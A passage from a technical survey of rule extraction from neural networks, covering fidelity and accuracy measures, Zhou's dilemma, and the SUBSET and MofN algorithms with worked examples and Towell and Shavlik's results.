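The network was wrong on 3.7% of examples and the rules on 6%. They disagree on 2.3% of examples if the rules repeat all the network's mistakes, and on 9.7% if they repeat none, so fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%. The ratio of accuracies is almost at the top of that range. The range is wider for a second task, in which the answer depends on three of the ten numbers. The network's accuracy there was 91.9% and the rules' was 83.4%, so fidelity is between 75.3% and 91.5%.

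The algorithm's design gives some reason to doubt the top of the range. The algorithm uses the training examples' correct labels, rather than the network's answers, to learn the rules that link the last hidden layer to the answer, so nothing in that step pushes the rules to reproduce the network's mistakes. Trieu and Son could settle the matter by comparing the rules' answers with the network's on each example, using data they already have.

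Johansson and colleagues made that comparison, and their results show how misleading accuracy can be as a measure of fidelity. On a data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, the networks were right 64.9% of the time and the trees 64.7%. The ratio of these accuracies would suggest nearly perfect fidelity, but the trees and networks disagreed on 17.7% of applicants. The network was right in about half of these disagreements, and the tree was right in the other half. On a software-engineering data set called pc1req, the trees were slightly more accurate than the networks (69.1% against 68.3%) and disagreed with them on 14.7% of cases.

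Fuller and Wilson describe another easily misread figure, the "rule accuracy" that some software calculates only on inputs where the rules and the network agree. This excludes every case where the network is right and the rules disagree with it. For one method on one of the bank data sets, rule accuracy on the training records was 91.2%, but the rules were right on only 87.3% of all those records.

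### Four criteria for judging extracted rules

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed four criteria for evaluating extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Later researchers widely adopted this scheme. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs classify test examples in the same way. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the antecedents in each.

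Consistency has the least settled meaning of the four. Some researchers use it to mean that the rules themselves are stable, which is stricter than requiring stable answers, since two differently worded rule sets can give the same answers. Trieu and Son use it to mean stable accuracy across splits of the data. They report that ECLAIRE's rules reached 99.5% accuracy on one split and only about 65% on another, while their own system varied less. Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them at once.

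Consistency can also conflict with fidelity. If two training runs produce networks that disagree on 10% of inputs, perfectly faithful rules extracted from them must disagree on the same 10%. Whether that disagreement is a defect depends on whether the rules are meant to explain the task or one particular network. Someone who wants to test only the extraction method should run it several times on the same network.

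### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that fidelity and accuracy do not belong in the same list. He and his colleagues had published an algorithm that, depending on its settings, gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy or the other way round, and they had not said which settings to prefer. He writes $f_R(x)$ for the answer of the rules on input $x$, $f_N(x)$ for the network's answer and $h(x)$ for the correct one. Over a test set $X$,

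$$\text{fidelity}_R = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \ne f_N(x)\}$$

$$\text{accuracy}_R = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \ne h(x)\}$$

On a test example $t$ that the network gets wrong, where $f_N(t) \ne h(t)$, rules lose accuracy if they match the network and lose fidelity if they give the correct answer. Zhou notes that several researchers, including Towell and Shavlik, found extracted rules to be more accurate on new examples than the networks they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's level. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that converts a whole network into a list of rules. The full list always agrees with the network, so it has the same accuracy on test data.

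Zhou concludes that researchers had been pursuing two different goals under the name "rule extraction". The first is to obtain a classifier that is both accurate and readable, with the network as a tool. He calls this rule extraction "using" neural networks, considers it the principal goal, and would drop fidelity from its criteria. The second is to understand how a trained network works, which he calls rule extraction "for" neural networks. He would drop accuracy from the criteria for this second goal, because rules that are more accurate than the network cannot explain what it does.

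The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns only the inputs that the network gets wrong. With two classes, an input that the network gets right counts towards both fidelity and accuracy if the rules are right too, and towards neither if they are wrong. An input that the network gets wrong always counts towards exactly one of them. It follows that

$$\text{fidelity} + \text{accuracy} = 2 \cdot \text{Prob}\{\text{both right}\} + e_N$$

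so the sum can be as high as $2 - e_N$, and any change that makes the rules right on more of the inputs that the network gets right improves both measures. On Trieu and Son's second task, for example, the network was wrong on 8.1% of examples and the rules on 16.6%. At least 8.5% of the examples must therefore be ones that the network gets right and the rules get wrong. Correcting those would raise fidelity and accuracy together, and only after that would anyone have to choose between them.

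Fuller and Wilson's results show that choosing a classifier by fidelity can mean choosing the less accurate one when its network is poor. One of their methods, DIMLP, uses a specially designed network whose rules always match it on the training data. On bank records labelled by a linear formula, that network and its rules were both right only 81.0% of the time. The other method started from a standard network that was right on 95.7% of the training records. Its rules agreed with that network on only 89.8% of them, but were right on 87.5%.

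Fidelity can be useful even when the goal is accuracy. Johansson and colleagues explain that people fit a tree to a network's predictions instead of the original labels because a well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in the data, so its predictions may be better training targets. They cite experiments in which trees made this way often outperformed trees learned directly from the data. The tree is trained to imitate the network, but its user judges it by accuracy. This is compatible with Zhou's view, which concerns how to evaluate rules, not how to produce them.

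*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) makes the same division, using fidelity for one task and accuracy on new data for the other. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, also endorses the division and sees no coherent position between the two. Accuracy matters if the rules will replace the network, and fidelity matters if the network stays in use and the rules serve to explain it.

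Fidelity can matter even when the rules will replace the network. Suppose a hospital has tested a network for two years and now wants rules to do the same job on simpler equipment. The test results apply only to a system that behaves as the network did, so the hospital has good reason to want fidelity. If it chose more accurate rules instead, it would have to run new tests.

### Auditing a network that stays in use

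Fidelity matters to someone auditing a deployed network, as Zhou and Bewley both say. Bewley calls it "an actively bad result" if the rules generalise better than the network, because they may then hide its limitations. For example, the rule catches the burglar with the stolen phone, but the network doesn't. An auditor who read only the rule would miss this flaw and approve the network.

Zhou's claim that accuracy is useless for this purpose needs a qualification. The accuracy of the rules doesn't measure how well they explain the network, but an auditor still needs the correct answers to measure fidelity separately on the inputs the network gets right and those it gets wrong. The auditor is looking for mistakes, and overall fidelity may come almost entirely from inputs the network gets right. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules, for instance, reproduced only 10% of the network's mistakes.

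For two-class tasks, the formula for the sum of fidelity and accuracy gives this split from three commonly published figures. The last two columns below are calculated this way from the averages that Johansson and colleagues report.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants (german) | 64.9% | 64.7% | 82.3% | 86% | 75% |
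| Diabetes | 76.5% | 74.8% | 88.6% | 91% | 79% |
| Sonar | 84.1% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 76% | 49% |
| Average of all 25 | 80.6% | 77.9% | 88.3% | 91% | 77% |

In each row, the trees are less faithful where the network is wrong, probably because many of its mistakes are borderline cases that a simplified copy can easily classify differently. On the sonar data, the trees reproduce only about half of the network's mistakes, no better than chance, so an auditor could hardly use them to find where such a network fails.

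Zhou's second goal is to understand how the network works, but his measure compares only answers. In a house where someone always boils the kettle soon after a family phone connects, a rule based on the kettle could match a network that responds only to the phone. The rule's fidelity on real evenings would be almost perfect, but it would give the wrong reason for the network's answers. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* treats faithfulness to a model's inner workings as a separate property, internal fidelity, and notes that it is hard to assess. Artificial inputs that break the usual pattern, such as a phone connecting when nobody boils the kettle, would expose the mistake in this case, which is one reason for an auditor to add them to the real ones.

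Bewley is mainly concerned with agents, systems that take a series of actions, each affecting the situation they face next. A copy that steers a car slightly differently from the original will gradually reach positions on the road that the original never visits. Its fidelity can therefore differ between the situations the original encounters and those the copy encounters. In one of Bewley's earlier experiments, the largest decision trees matched the driving systems they copied on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley regards the situations the original encounters as the obvious default for explaining an agent. He questions a study that trained a tree on the situations the tree itself encountered and then used it to prove properties of the original.

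Even a well-chosen average does not show which rules to trust. Johansson and colleagues therefore attach a separate fidelity estimate to every leaf of the tree. They set aside a third of the training examples, train the network and the tree on the rest, and use that third to correct the tree's overconfident estimates. The corrected estimates were within one percentage point of the true fidelity on average. The trees were about as faithful as before, but the networks' accuracy fell by 0.7 points because they had fewer examples to learn from.

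They tried this on a network with five hidden layers and 91,456 parameters, trained on 12,665 molecules to predict which ones block a liver enzyme that breaks down drugs. One extracted rule is that molecules with a low value on a standard measure of solubility do not block the enzyme, and its estimated fidelity is between 96% and 100%. For another group, with a higher value on the same measure and a moderate share of a certain type of carbon atom, the estimate is between 45% and 66%. A chemist could check the first rule against what is known about the enzyme and learn something about the network. For the second group, the tree matches the network little better than guessing would, so the chemist would have to study the network's answers directly.

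## Searching for sets of links that switch a unit on

The earliest extraction methods search for sets of inputs that are enough on their own to switch a unit on. Saito and Nakano (1988) described one such method in *Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model*. Fu (1991) presented another, the KT algorithm, in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik compared a third, SUBSET, with their own M-of-N method. They call SUBSET a "straw man" but also say that subset methods were the state of the art in the published literature.

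The signs of the weights simplify the search. Signals are never negative, so an input with a positive weight can only help to switch the unit on, and an input with a negative weight can only hinder it. A rule for when the unit is on therefore never needs to require a positively weighted input to be off or a negatively weighted input to be on. Each of the $n$ inputs is either absent from the rule or present in its one useful form, which gives $2^n$ possible if-parts instead of $3^n$.

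### A unit with four links

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the search with a unit A that has links from B, C, D and E. The links from B, C and D have the same weight, and the link from E has the negative of that weight. Suppose these weights are 4 and −4, and A's threshold is 6.

The search starts with single conditions and finds that none is enough. Pairs fail too. B and C add up to 8, but the sum drops to 4 if E is on. All four sets of three conditions succeed. B, C and D add up to 12, and still to 8 if E is on. B and C with E off add up to 8, and D could only increase that. The same holds for B and D, and for C and D, when E is off. The set of all four conditions also succeeds, but any input that satisfies it already satisfies a shorter rule, so the algorithm deletes it. Four rules remain:

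- if B and C and D, then A
- if B and C and not E, then A
- if B and D and not E, then A
- if C and D and not E, then A

These rules cover every way of choosing three conditions from B, C, D and "not E", so the single rule "3 of {B, C, D, not E}" is equivalent to them. The search doesn't look for such patterns, so a reader has to spot them.

### Reasons first, then exceptions

SUBSET handles positive and negative links in separate searches. At each hidden and output unit, it takes three steps:

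1. It looks for sets of positive links whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
2. For each such set, it looks for the smallest sets of negative links that would cancel it, meaning that they are heavy enough to bring the sum back down to the threshold.
3. It writes the rule that the unit is on if the whole positive set is on and no cancelling set is entirely on.

In the example, B and C together exceed the threshold by 2. E subtracts 4, which brings the total below the threshold, so the rule is "B and C and not E". B, C and D together exceed the threshold by 6, which is more than E subtracts, so their rule has no exception.

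The first search can't stop at the smallest sets, because it would miss {B, C, D}. That set contains {B, C}, but it is the only positive set that still switches the unit on when E is on. The second search needs only the smallest cancelling sets, because any larger one contains a smaller one that already blocks the rule.

SUBSET writes each exception as a separate rule. It introduces a new term Z, writes "if E, then Z", and makes the main rule "if B and C and not Z, then A". If the user allows up to $\beta_p$ positive sets per unit and up to $\beta_n$ cancelling sets per positive set, a unit can produce up to $\beta_p(1+\beta_n)$ rules.

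### Why the full search is exact

With no limits on either search, the rules reproduce an on/off unit perfectly. For any input that turns the unit on, let $S$ be the set of positive links that are on. The weights in $S$ must sum to more than the threshold, so the first search has found $S$. The negative links that are on can't include a set that cancels $S$, or the unit would be off. The rule for $S$ therefore holds, and there is no error of omission.

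When a rule holds for an input, every link in the rule's positive set $P$ is on. The negative links that are on are too light to cancel $P$, and any other positive links can only raise the sum, so the unit is on and there is no error of commission. If every unit in a network is on or off, chaining such rules from layer to layer reproduces the whole network.

### Why nobody runs it on a large unit

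Each additional link doubles the number of possible sets, so 30 links have about a billion subsets and 60 have about a billion billion. A search can skip many of them. If the heaviest link can't exceed the threshold alone, no single link can. If a partly built set would fall short even with all the links still available to it, every set that starts that way fails. Towell and Shavlik use this type of search, called branch and bound. The search can still grow exponentially in general, because the number of successful sets can grow exponentially too. For example, if 20 links have equal weights and at least ten are needed to exceed the threshold, any ten form a smallest set, which gives 184,756 separate rules.

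Low-weight links can add many rules even when they seldom change the answer. For the eleven-link unit from earlier (threshold 10.9, three large links of 6.1, five light ones of 1.1 and three of −1.1), the rule "2 of the 3 large" is wrong on only 30 of the 2,048 inputs. Removing those errors takes 88 conjunctive rules instead of three:

- One rule requires all three large inputs and nothing else, since the opposing links can't cancel them.
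- 84 rules require two large inputs and two light conditions, each of which is either a supporting input that is on or an opposing input that is off. There are 3 pairs of large inputs and 28 pairs of light conditions.
- Three rules require one large input and all eight light conditions.

All but one of the 88 rules mention light links.

### Which limit causes which error

Practical versions cut the search short. The eleven-link unit shows what happens when SUBSET's two searches return less than everything.

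| Positive sets kept | Cancelling sets kept | Omissions | Commissions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All | None | 0 | 48 | 97.7% |
| Only the three pairs of large links | All | 488 | 0 | 76.2% |
| Only the three pairs of large links | None | 3 | 27 | 98.5% |

The second row has only errors of commission because the rules are missing their exceptions, and the third has only errors of omission because whole rules are missing.

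The third row has surprisingly many errors. With all its exceptions, the rule for a pair of large links applies only when at most one opposing input is on. In the network, a low-weight supporting input can offset an opposing one, but the search dropped the positive sets whose rules would allow for this. Dropping the exceptions as well gives the "2 of the 3 large" rule again, with far fewer errors in total. When only a few positive sets can be kept, leaving out the exceptions too may therefore improve fidelity, but this is unsuitable if errors of commission are unacceptable.

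Limiting the number of cancelling sets a search can find causes the most errors when a unit has many low-weight opposing links. If a positive set exceeds the threshold by 5 and the unit has 20 opposing links of weight −1.1, any five of those links cancel it. The rule for that positive set then has 15,504 exceptions, and a search that stops after ten or a hundred misses nearly all of them.

### A ceiling on antecedents

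Saito and Nakano limited the length of rules instead. With at most four antecedents per rule, a unit with sixty links has about half a million candidates, which is manageable. However, the search can't find any condition that needs more than four links, and those are the conditions in which low-weight links add up.

How much this matters depends on the ceiling. On the eleven-link unit, a ceiling of four leaves 85 of the 88 rules, which together miss 3 of the 1,000 accepted inputs, while a ceiling of three leaves one rule, which misses 744. Neither ceiling causes errors of commission, because each remaining rule guarantees that the unit is on.

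Towell and Shavlik object that a ceiling that suits one domain may be wrong for another, and that some problems clearly need long rules. Judging by the original rules for one of their DNA tasks, even the lowest safe ceiling could mean considering more than 100,000 sets. SUBSET therefore limits the number of rules rather than their length.

A ceiling can also cause errors of commission if the method doesn't check that a rule always holds. Saito and Nakano had no names for the hidden units, so they looked for rules linking the network's inputs directly to its outputs. To test a candidate, their method turns on the inputs the rule requires, leaves all others off and checks that the network accepts. It then turns on the inputs the rule forbids as well and checks that the network rejects. Inputs the rule doesn't mention stay off throughout.

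One of the artificial problems that Towell and Shavlik used shows how this can go wrong. The correct answer is yes when exactly two of six conditions hold. Each correct conjunctive rule has to name the two that hold and the four that don't, so it has six antecedents, and covering every case takes 15 such rules. If rules are limited to four antecedents, a candidate might require the first two conditions and forbid the next two. It passes both tests, because a network that has learned the problem accepts when only the first two conditions hold and rejects when the first four do. But the rule omits the fifth and sixth conditions, and the network rejects if either of them also holds, so the rule is wrong in three of the four cases it covers.

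A unit-by-unit search could handle the same problem with short rules if the network had one hidden unit for "at least two" and another for "at least three", because no rule for either unit would need more than three antecedents.

The ceiling made the search feasible, but Saito and Nakano's method still produced more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs. If the other outputs were similar, the full set would have more than 9,000 rules. Towell and Shavlik comment that the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules".

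### What the limits cost in practice

Towell and Shavlik chose limits for SUBSET that produced rule sets they considered a reasonable size: 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. These rules agreed with the networks 87% and 86% of the time, respectively, and Towell and Shavlik write that closer agreement generally takes many more rules. To get a promoter rule set short enough to print, they tightened the limits much further, and the resulting rules were wrong on about a quarter of the examples. They limited positive and cancelling sets together, so readers can't tell from their figures which limit did more harm.

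In their 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik add that a limited search tends to produce repetitive rules with if-parts that are hard to interpret. The printed promoter rules include a small example. Three of them say that a binding region is present if any two of three intermediate conditions hold, which takes three lines where "2 of 3" would do. (The comparison with M-of-N rules on the same data comes with the method that produces them.)

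A limited search can fail even on a simple task. Four short rules completely describe another of the artificial problems, and Towell and Shavlik started networks on it from several deliberately damaged versions of those rules. In one case the network reliably learned the problem from half of the 432 possible examples, but SUBSET never extracted a correct rule set, however many training examples were used. In a case where SUBSET failed, the M-of-N method recovered correct rules, but they contained several useless antecedents. The trained network had probably kept some weight on irrelevant inputs, and sets containing those inputs may have used up SUBSET's quota.

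Fu's algorithm could make such losses visible because it learns disconfirming rules, which give conditions for a unit to be off, as well as confirming ones. In the four-link example, any two of "not B", "not C", "not D" and "E" keep the sum at 4 or less, so six short rules cover every case in which the unit is off. If a rule set contains only confirming rules, an input that satisfies none of them counts as rejected, whether the network rejects it or the search missed a rule that would accept it. If the set contains both kinds and each rule is guaranteed to hold, an input that satisfies none of them is one that the limited search left undecided. The share of such inputs in a sample measures the loss caused by the search limits.

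## Grouping similar links into M-of-N rules

The subset search found four rules for unit A, and a reader had to notice that together they mean "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Towell and Shavlik saw this pattern so often in SUBSET's output that they designed an algorithm, MofN, to look for it directly. MofN treats links of similar weight as interchangeable. If B, C and D count equally, only the number that are on matters, so MofN doesn't need to search through individual combinations.

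Grouping makes the search much smaller. Ten links with different weights can produce up to 1,024 different totals, but ten links with the same weight can produce only eleven. The eleven-link unit from earlier sections has 2,048 input combinations, but only 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 combinations of how many links are on in each of its three groups. Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links into a unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

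### The six steps

MofN works through the hidden and output units as follows:

1. It sorts each unit's links into groups of similar weight. Every link starts as a group of its own, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. It gives every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. It removes groups that seem to have no effect on whether the unit switches on.
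4. It freezes the remaining weights and retrains the thresholds by backpropagation, with a steeper activation curve so that units behave more like switches.
5. It writes one weighted rule per unit, which holds when the weights of the true antecedents add up to more than the threshold.
6. It replaces the weights with plain M-of-N conditions if five rules or fewer are enough. Otherwise it leaves the weighted rule as it is.

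The seven-link unit with the threshold of 10.9 is Towell and Shavlik's example. Shavlik (1992) uses it again in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* and gives the weights before averaging: 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 on the heavy links, and 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on the light ones. Step 1 produces two groups, and step 2 sets their weights to 6.1 and about 1.1. The light links can never change whether the total exceeds the threshold, so step 3 removes their group, leaving nothing for step 4 to correct. Step 5 gives "$6.1 \times$ the number true among A, C and F exceeds 10.9", and step 6 shortens this to "2 of {A, C, F}".

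Averaging causes no errors here either. With the original weights, one heavy link and all the light ones total at most 10.5, and two heavy links total at least 12.1, so the final rule gives the same output as the original unit on all 128 input combinations.

Step 6 takes more work when two groups survive. Towell and Shavlik give the example

$$10.0 < 5.1 \times \text{true}\{B, C, D, E\} + 3.5 \times \text{true}\{X, Y, Z\}$$

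where "true" counts the true antecedents in a set. Two from the first set give 10.2, which is enough. One from the first and two from the second give 12.1, and all three from the second give 10.5. The weighted rule therefore becomes three rules without weights: 2 of {B, C, D, E}; 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}; or X, Y and Z together.

Grouping can greatly reduce the number of rules even when the light links are kept. Describing the eleven-link unit exactly took 88 conjunctive rules. Five M-of-N rules are enough if supporting and opposing links are grouped separately, as in MofN. Three are enough if an opposing input that is off counts the same as a supporting input that is on, which gives eight light conditions. The unit then switches on when all 3 large inputs are on, when 2 of the 3 are on and at least 2 of the 8 light conditions hold, or when 1 of the 3 is on and all 8 light conditions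 hold.

Steps 5 and 6 only restate the unit as a rule, so they cause no errors. Any disagreement with the original network comes from the first four steps or from treating graded signals as on or off.

### Two tests for removing a group

Step 3 uses two tests that give very different assurances. The first compares the totals that the other groups can reach with the amounts that the group being tested can add or subtract. If those amounts can never move a total across the threshold, the group cannot affect the result on any input. This test removes the light links in the seven-link unit.

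However, the proof applies to the unit after averaging, which may differ from the unit in the trained network. Suppose a unit has ten links of weight 0.1 and ten of weight −0.1. The two sets are only 0.2 apart, so step 1 merges them into one group with an average weight of zero. The test then removes the group because links of weight zero can't affect the result. In the original unit, the same twenty links could shift the sum by anything from −1 to +1.

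The second test is a heuristic. MofN runs every training example through the network, sets each group's contribution to zero in turn, and checks whether the unit receiving it switches on or off. It removes any group that never causes a switch. This shows only that the group didn't matter on the training examples. If a group makes no difference on any of 95 examples, it could still matter for up to 3.1% of inputs at the 95% confidence level. With 900 examples, the limit falls to 0.3%. Both figures assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

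Testing groups one at a time can also mislead, because the effect of removing one group depends on which others remain. On the eleven-link unit, removing only the light supporting links changes the answer for 360 of the 2,048 inputs, since nothing then offsets the opposing links. Removing only the opposing links changes 48 answers, and removing both groups changes 30. With a reasonable number of varied training examples, the test would probably keep both groups, even though removing both changes fewer answers than removing either one alone.

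The test can also remove two groups that are unnecessary individually but needed together. Suppose that on some training example the heavy links give a total of 9 against a threshold of 10, while one light group adds 1.5 and another adds 1.4. The unit stays on without the first group (10.4) and without the second (10.5), so neither counts as necessary on this example. Removing both leaves a total of 9 and switches the unit off, so the test can cause errors even on the examples it used.

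The 1991 paper by Towell and Shavlik describes the heuristic slightly differently, as keeping a group only if it is necessary for classifying some training example correctly. A group whose only effect is to make the network give wrong answers would therefore be removed, and the rules would not reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

### What retraining the thresholds can repair

Removing links with a nonzero average contribution leaves the old threshold too high or too low. Suppose a unit switches on when its weighted input exceeds a threshold of 7. It has four links of weight 2 and ten of weight 0.3, and each input is on half the time, independently of the others. The unit always switches on when all four heavy inputs are on, and never when two or fewer are. When exactly three are on, they contribute 6, so the unit also needs at least four light inputs, which happens in 848 of the 1,024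 light combinations.

If someone removes the ten light links and leaves the threshold at 7, the rule becomes "4 of 4". It then misses every input where exactly three heavy links are on and the light links make up the difference. There are four ways to have three heavy links on, each with 848 sufficient light combinations, so the rule makes errors of omission on 4 × 848 = 3,392 of the 16,384 possible inputs, or 20.7%. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 compensates for the 1.5 that the light links added on average, and the rule becomes "3 of 4". Its only errors are then errors of commission, which occur when exactly three heavy links are on with one of the other 176 light combinations. That is 704 inputs, or 4.3%.

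The new threshold removes about four fifths of the errors and changes the kind of error that remains. No other threshold could do better, because when exactly three heavy links are on, the right answer depends on light inputs that the shortened unit no longer receives, and any threshold gives the same answer in all those cases. Changing the threshold can make up only for the average contribution of the missing links.

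MofN would almost certainly have kept this low-weight group after testing it, because the correct output for a fifth of all inputs depends on it. In practice, the losses that retraining must repair are usually smaller, and include those caused by averaging.

This step also targets accuracy rather than fidelity. Towell and Shavlik introduce it because the altered network may have a much higher error rate than it had at the end of training, and they retrain by backpropagation, apparently towards the correct answers. Thresholds set this way make the rules more accurate on the training examples, whether or not the original network classified those examples correctly. The algorithm as a whole therefore pursues both fidelity and accuracy, the two goals in Zhou's dilemma.

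### Results on the DNA tasks

Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with SUBSET on 106 promoter examples and 1,000 splice-junction examples. They drew the splice-junction examples at random from a set of 3,190 because processing the full set would have taken too long. In the full set, about a quarter of the examples mark the end of a retained stretch of DNA, another quarter mark the start of one, and the rest mark neither.

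They used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They repeated this ten times for each task. Training stopped when every output was within 0.2 of its target, after 500 passes through the examples, or when five passes brought no improvement.

On promoters held out for testing, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's. They were also more accurate than three systems that use no neural network: EITHER, which corrects the original rules directly; C4.5, which learns decision trees from the examples alone and turns them into rules; and LINUS, which gives C4.5 the conclusions of the original rules as extra inputs. The results for EITHER came from another researcher's thesis. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks were statistically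 indistinguishable, and SUBSET was much worse. EITHER could not be tested on splice junctions because it does not handle rules with negation.

Towell and Shavlik suggest that MofN is more accurate on promoters because a network can adjust rules in much smaller steps and because M-of-N rules suit the task. A protein can attach to DNA at several points, and a promoter works if enough of those bonds form. Towell and Shavlik reject the explanation that M-of-N rules are more expressive, since ordinary conjunctive rules can express the same conditions at greater length. If MofN does well because its rules suit this task, that would limit how far the result carries over to other subjects, and Towell and Shavlik call for tests on a wider range of problems.

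MofN produces much smaller rule sets than SUBSET, which needed more than 300 rules for each task. MofN produces one rule per unit, and the promoter set printed in the paper has nine rules, compared with fourteen in the original domain theory. Step 6 had already simplified that set where possible, but five of the nine rules still contain weights. Individual MofN rules are slightly longer than SUBSET's and contain more negated conditions.

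The extracted rules can also be hard to read. One rule for the binding region about 35 letters before the gene gives a weight of 4.0 to each of five preferred letters, 1.5 to each of three second-best letters and −1.5 to certain unfavourable ones, and requires a total above 10. A sequence with three preferred letters scores 12 and passes. If the other two positions hold unfavourable letters, the score drops to 9 and the sequence fails. Because the lighter groups can change the result, dropping them would make the rule shorter but less faithful. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", though far clearer than 3,000 links.

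### How often the rules repeat the network's mistakes

The fidelity figures come from training examples. Towell and Shavlik report overall agreement, as well as separate figures for examples the network classified correctly and those it misclassified.

| Task | Method | Overall agreement | Where the network is right | Where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
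| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The promoter task has only two classes, so when a network is wrong, rules that give a different answer are right. MofN's rules corrected about nine in ten of the networks' mistakes on the promoter training examples this way. The splice-junction task has three classes, so rules can differ from a wrong network and still be wrong. SUBSET's rules repeated a larger share of the networks' mistakes than MofN's did on both tasks, although they agreed with the networks less often overall.

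The 99% in the last row can't be correct, because overall agreement is a weighted average of the two figures to its right, 98% and 10%. Rounding could explain the discrepancy only if the networks made almost no mistakes, but SUBSET's 90% and 24% average to 87% only if the networks were wrong on about 4.5% of the training promoters. If both methods worked on the same networks and the 98% and 10% are correct, MofN's overall agreement would be about 94%.

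Those two figures may not be correct either. Together with a network error rate of 4.5%, they would make the rules right on about 98% of the training promoters and the networks right on only 95 or 96%, but the 1991 paper describes the rules as losing some accuracy on training examples. The networks also made only about four mistakes on the 95 or so promoters in each training set. The promoter row is good evidence that MofN was more faithful than SUBSET, but neither 99% nor 10% is very reliable as an exact figure.

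The paper has a smaller discrepancy for splice junctions, where its text gives SUBSET's agreement as 87% and its table gives 86%. The table's figure fits the other values better, because MofN's row implies that the networks were wrong on about 3% of the training examples, which would put SUBSET's overall agreement at 85 or 86%.

### When leaving links out improves the answers

In his doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991), Towell called it surprising that extracted rules were often more accurate on new examples than the networks they came from. Towell and colleagues saw this pattern in their splice-junction experiments, where they gave each network five extra hidden units, each connected to a short stretch of the sequence, and then extracted rules. The rules made more errors than the networks on the training examples but slightly fewer on the test examples.

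These papers offer overfitting as the explanation. A network that fits its training examples too closely also learns coincidences in them. If promoters in a small training set happen to have a certain letter at an irrelevant position slightly more often than other sequences, backpropagation may give that letter a little weight. Many such weights can add up to a wrong answer on a new sequence. Rule extraction removes much of this influence by averaging links and discarding groups.

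Step 3 is well suited to this because its second test removes a group only when it made no difference to any training example. If such a group changes the answer on a new input, no training example supports the change. The change would sometimes be right, because the training data can lack a rare but real exception. But with few examples and many irrelevant inputs, coincidence is often the more likely cause.

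Towell and Shavlik could examine this more closely on the MONKS problems from the last section, because the correct rules for these artificial tasks are known. The first problem is defined by four short rules, and the second by exactly two of six conditions being true. Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules, for example by adding, deleting or swapping antecedents, and built a network from the result. They trained the network on a small share of the 432 possible examples until it fitted them, then extracted rules with both methods and tested the network and both rule sets on all 432. They repeated this with increasingly large training sets until the network and both rule sets made no errors or the examples ran out. They ran the whole procedure 25 times for each kind of damage.

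The networks could learn the training examples in 13 of the 20 damaged versions. In 12 of those 13, MofN reached a perfect score with fewer training examples than the network did. Where MofN's rules were perfect and the network was not, the network had still fitted every training example, so its errors were on other examples. Towell and Shavlik attribute these errors to chance correlations among low-weight links. In most cases MofN recovered the intended rules exactly. SUBSET usually needed more examples than either MofN or the network, which fits this explanation because SUBSET is designed to reproduce the whole unit and does not deliberately prune it.

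If a rule set is perfectly accurate, its fidelity equals the network's accuracy. If the network classified 410 of the 432 examples correctly, MofN's perfectly accurate rules would have a fidelity of 94.9%. The rules would disagree with the network only on the 22 examples it got wrong, so omitting the links would raise accuracy and lower fidelity.

The other seven versions were all of the second problem. In these, the network got stuck during training and never fitted its examples, and both extraction methods rarely recovered the right rules. Dropping light links can remove coincidences from a network that has learned the main pattern, but it can't add a pattern the network hasn't learned.

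Towell and Shavlik offer three further pieces of evidence for overfitting on the DNA tasks. The strongest comes from changing the training to reduce overfitting. In earlier tests, the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both tasks. After the change, the networks improved while the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant. This is what we would expect if the original networks had overfit, because the new training left fewer coincidences for extraction to remove.

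Their second argument is that the rules lose less accuracy than the networks between training and test examples. This is weak by itself, because SUBSET's rules also lose little accuracy but are poor on both sets of examples. The third is an analogy with pruning. Researchers had found that deleting superfluous links or units from a network could improve its results on new examples, and had generally given the same reason.

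They also argue that the form of the rules can't explain the advantage, because a network can express every M-of-N rule and much else. That doesn't follow, because a restriction to simple rules can help by excluding most of the ways to fit coincidences, provided that the true pattern is close to one of the remaining rules. This was the case on the MONKS problems, and probably to some extent on the DNA tasks. On a task where many small influences matter, the same restriction would exclude part of the true pattern.

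### Matching weights to a template

MofN works well only if a unit's weights fall into a few groups. Shavlik thinks this happens in networks built from rules but not in networks in general, though soft weight-sharing, a training method that draws weights together, might help. MofN also relies on training examples, both to remove groups and to reset thresholds. Alexander and Mozer's method needs neither groups nor examples. It compares a unit's weights with templates, which are ideal weight patterns that each represent one M-of-N rule, and chooses the closest. The method builds on earlier work by McMillan, whose templates covered a narrower range of rules.

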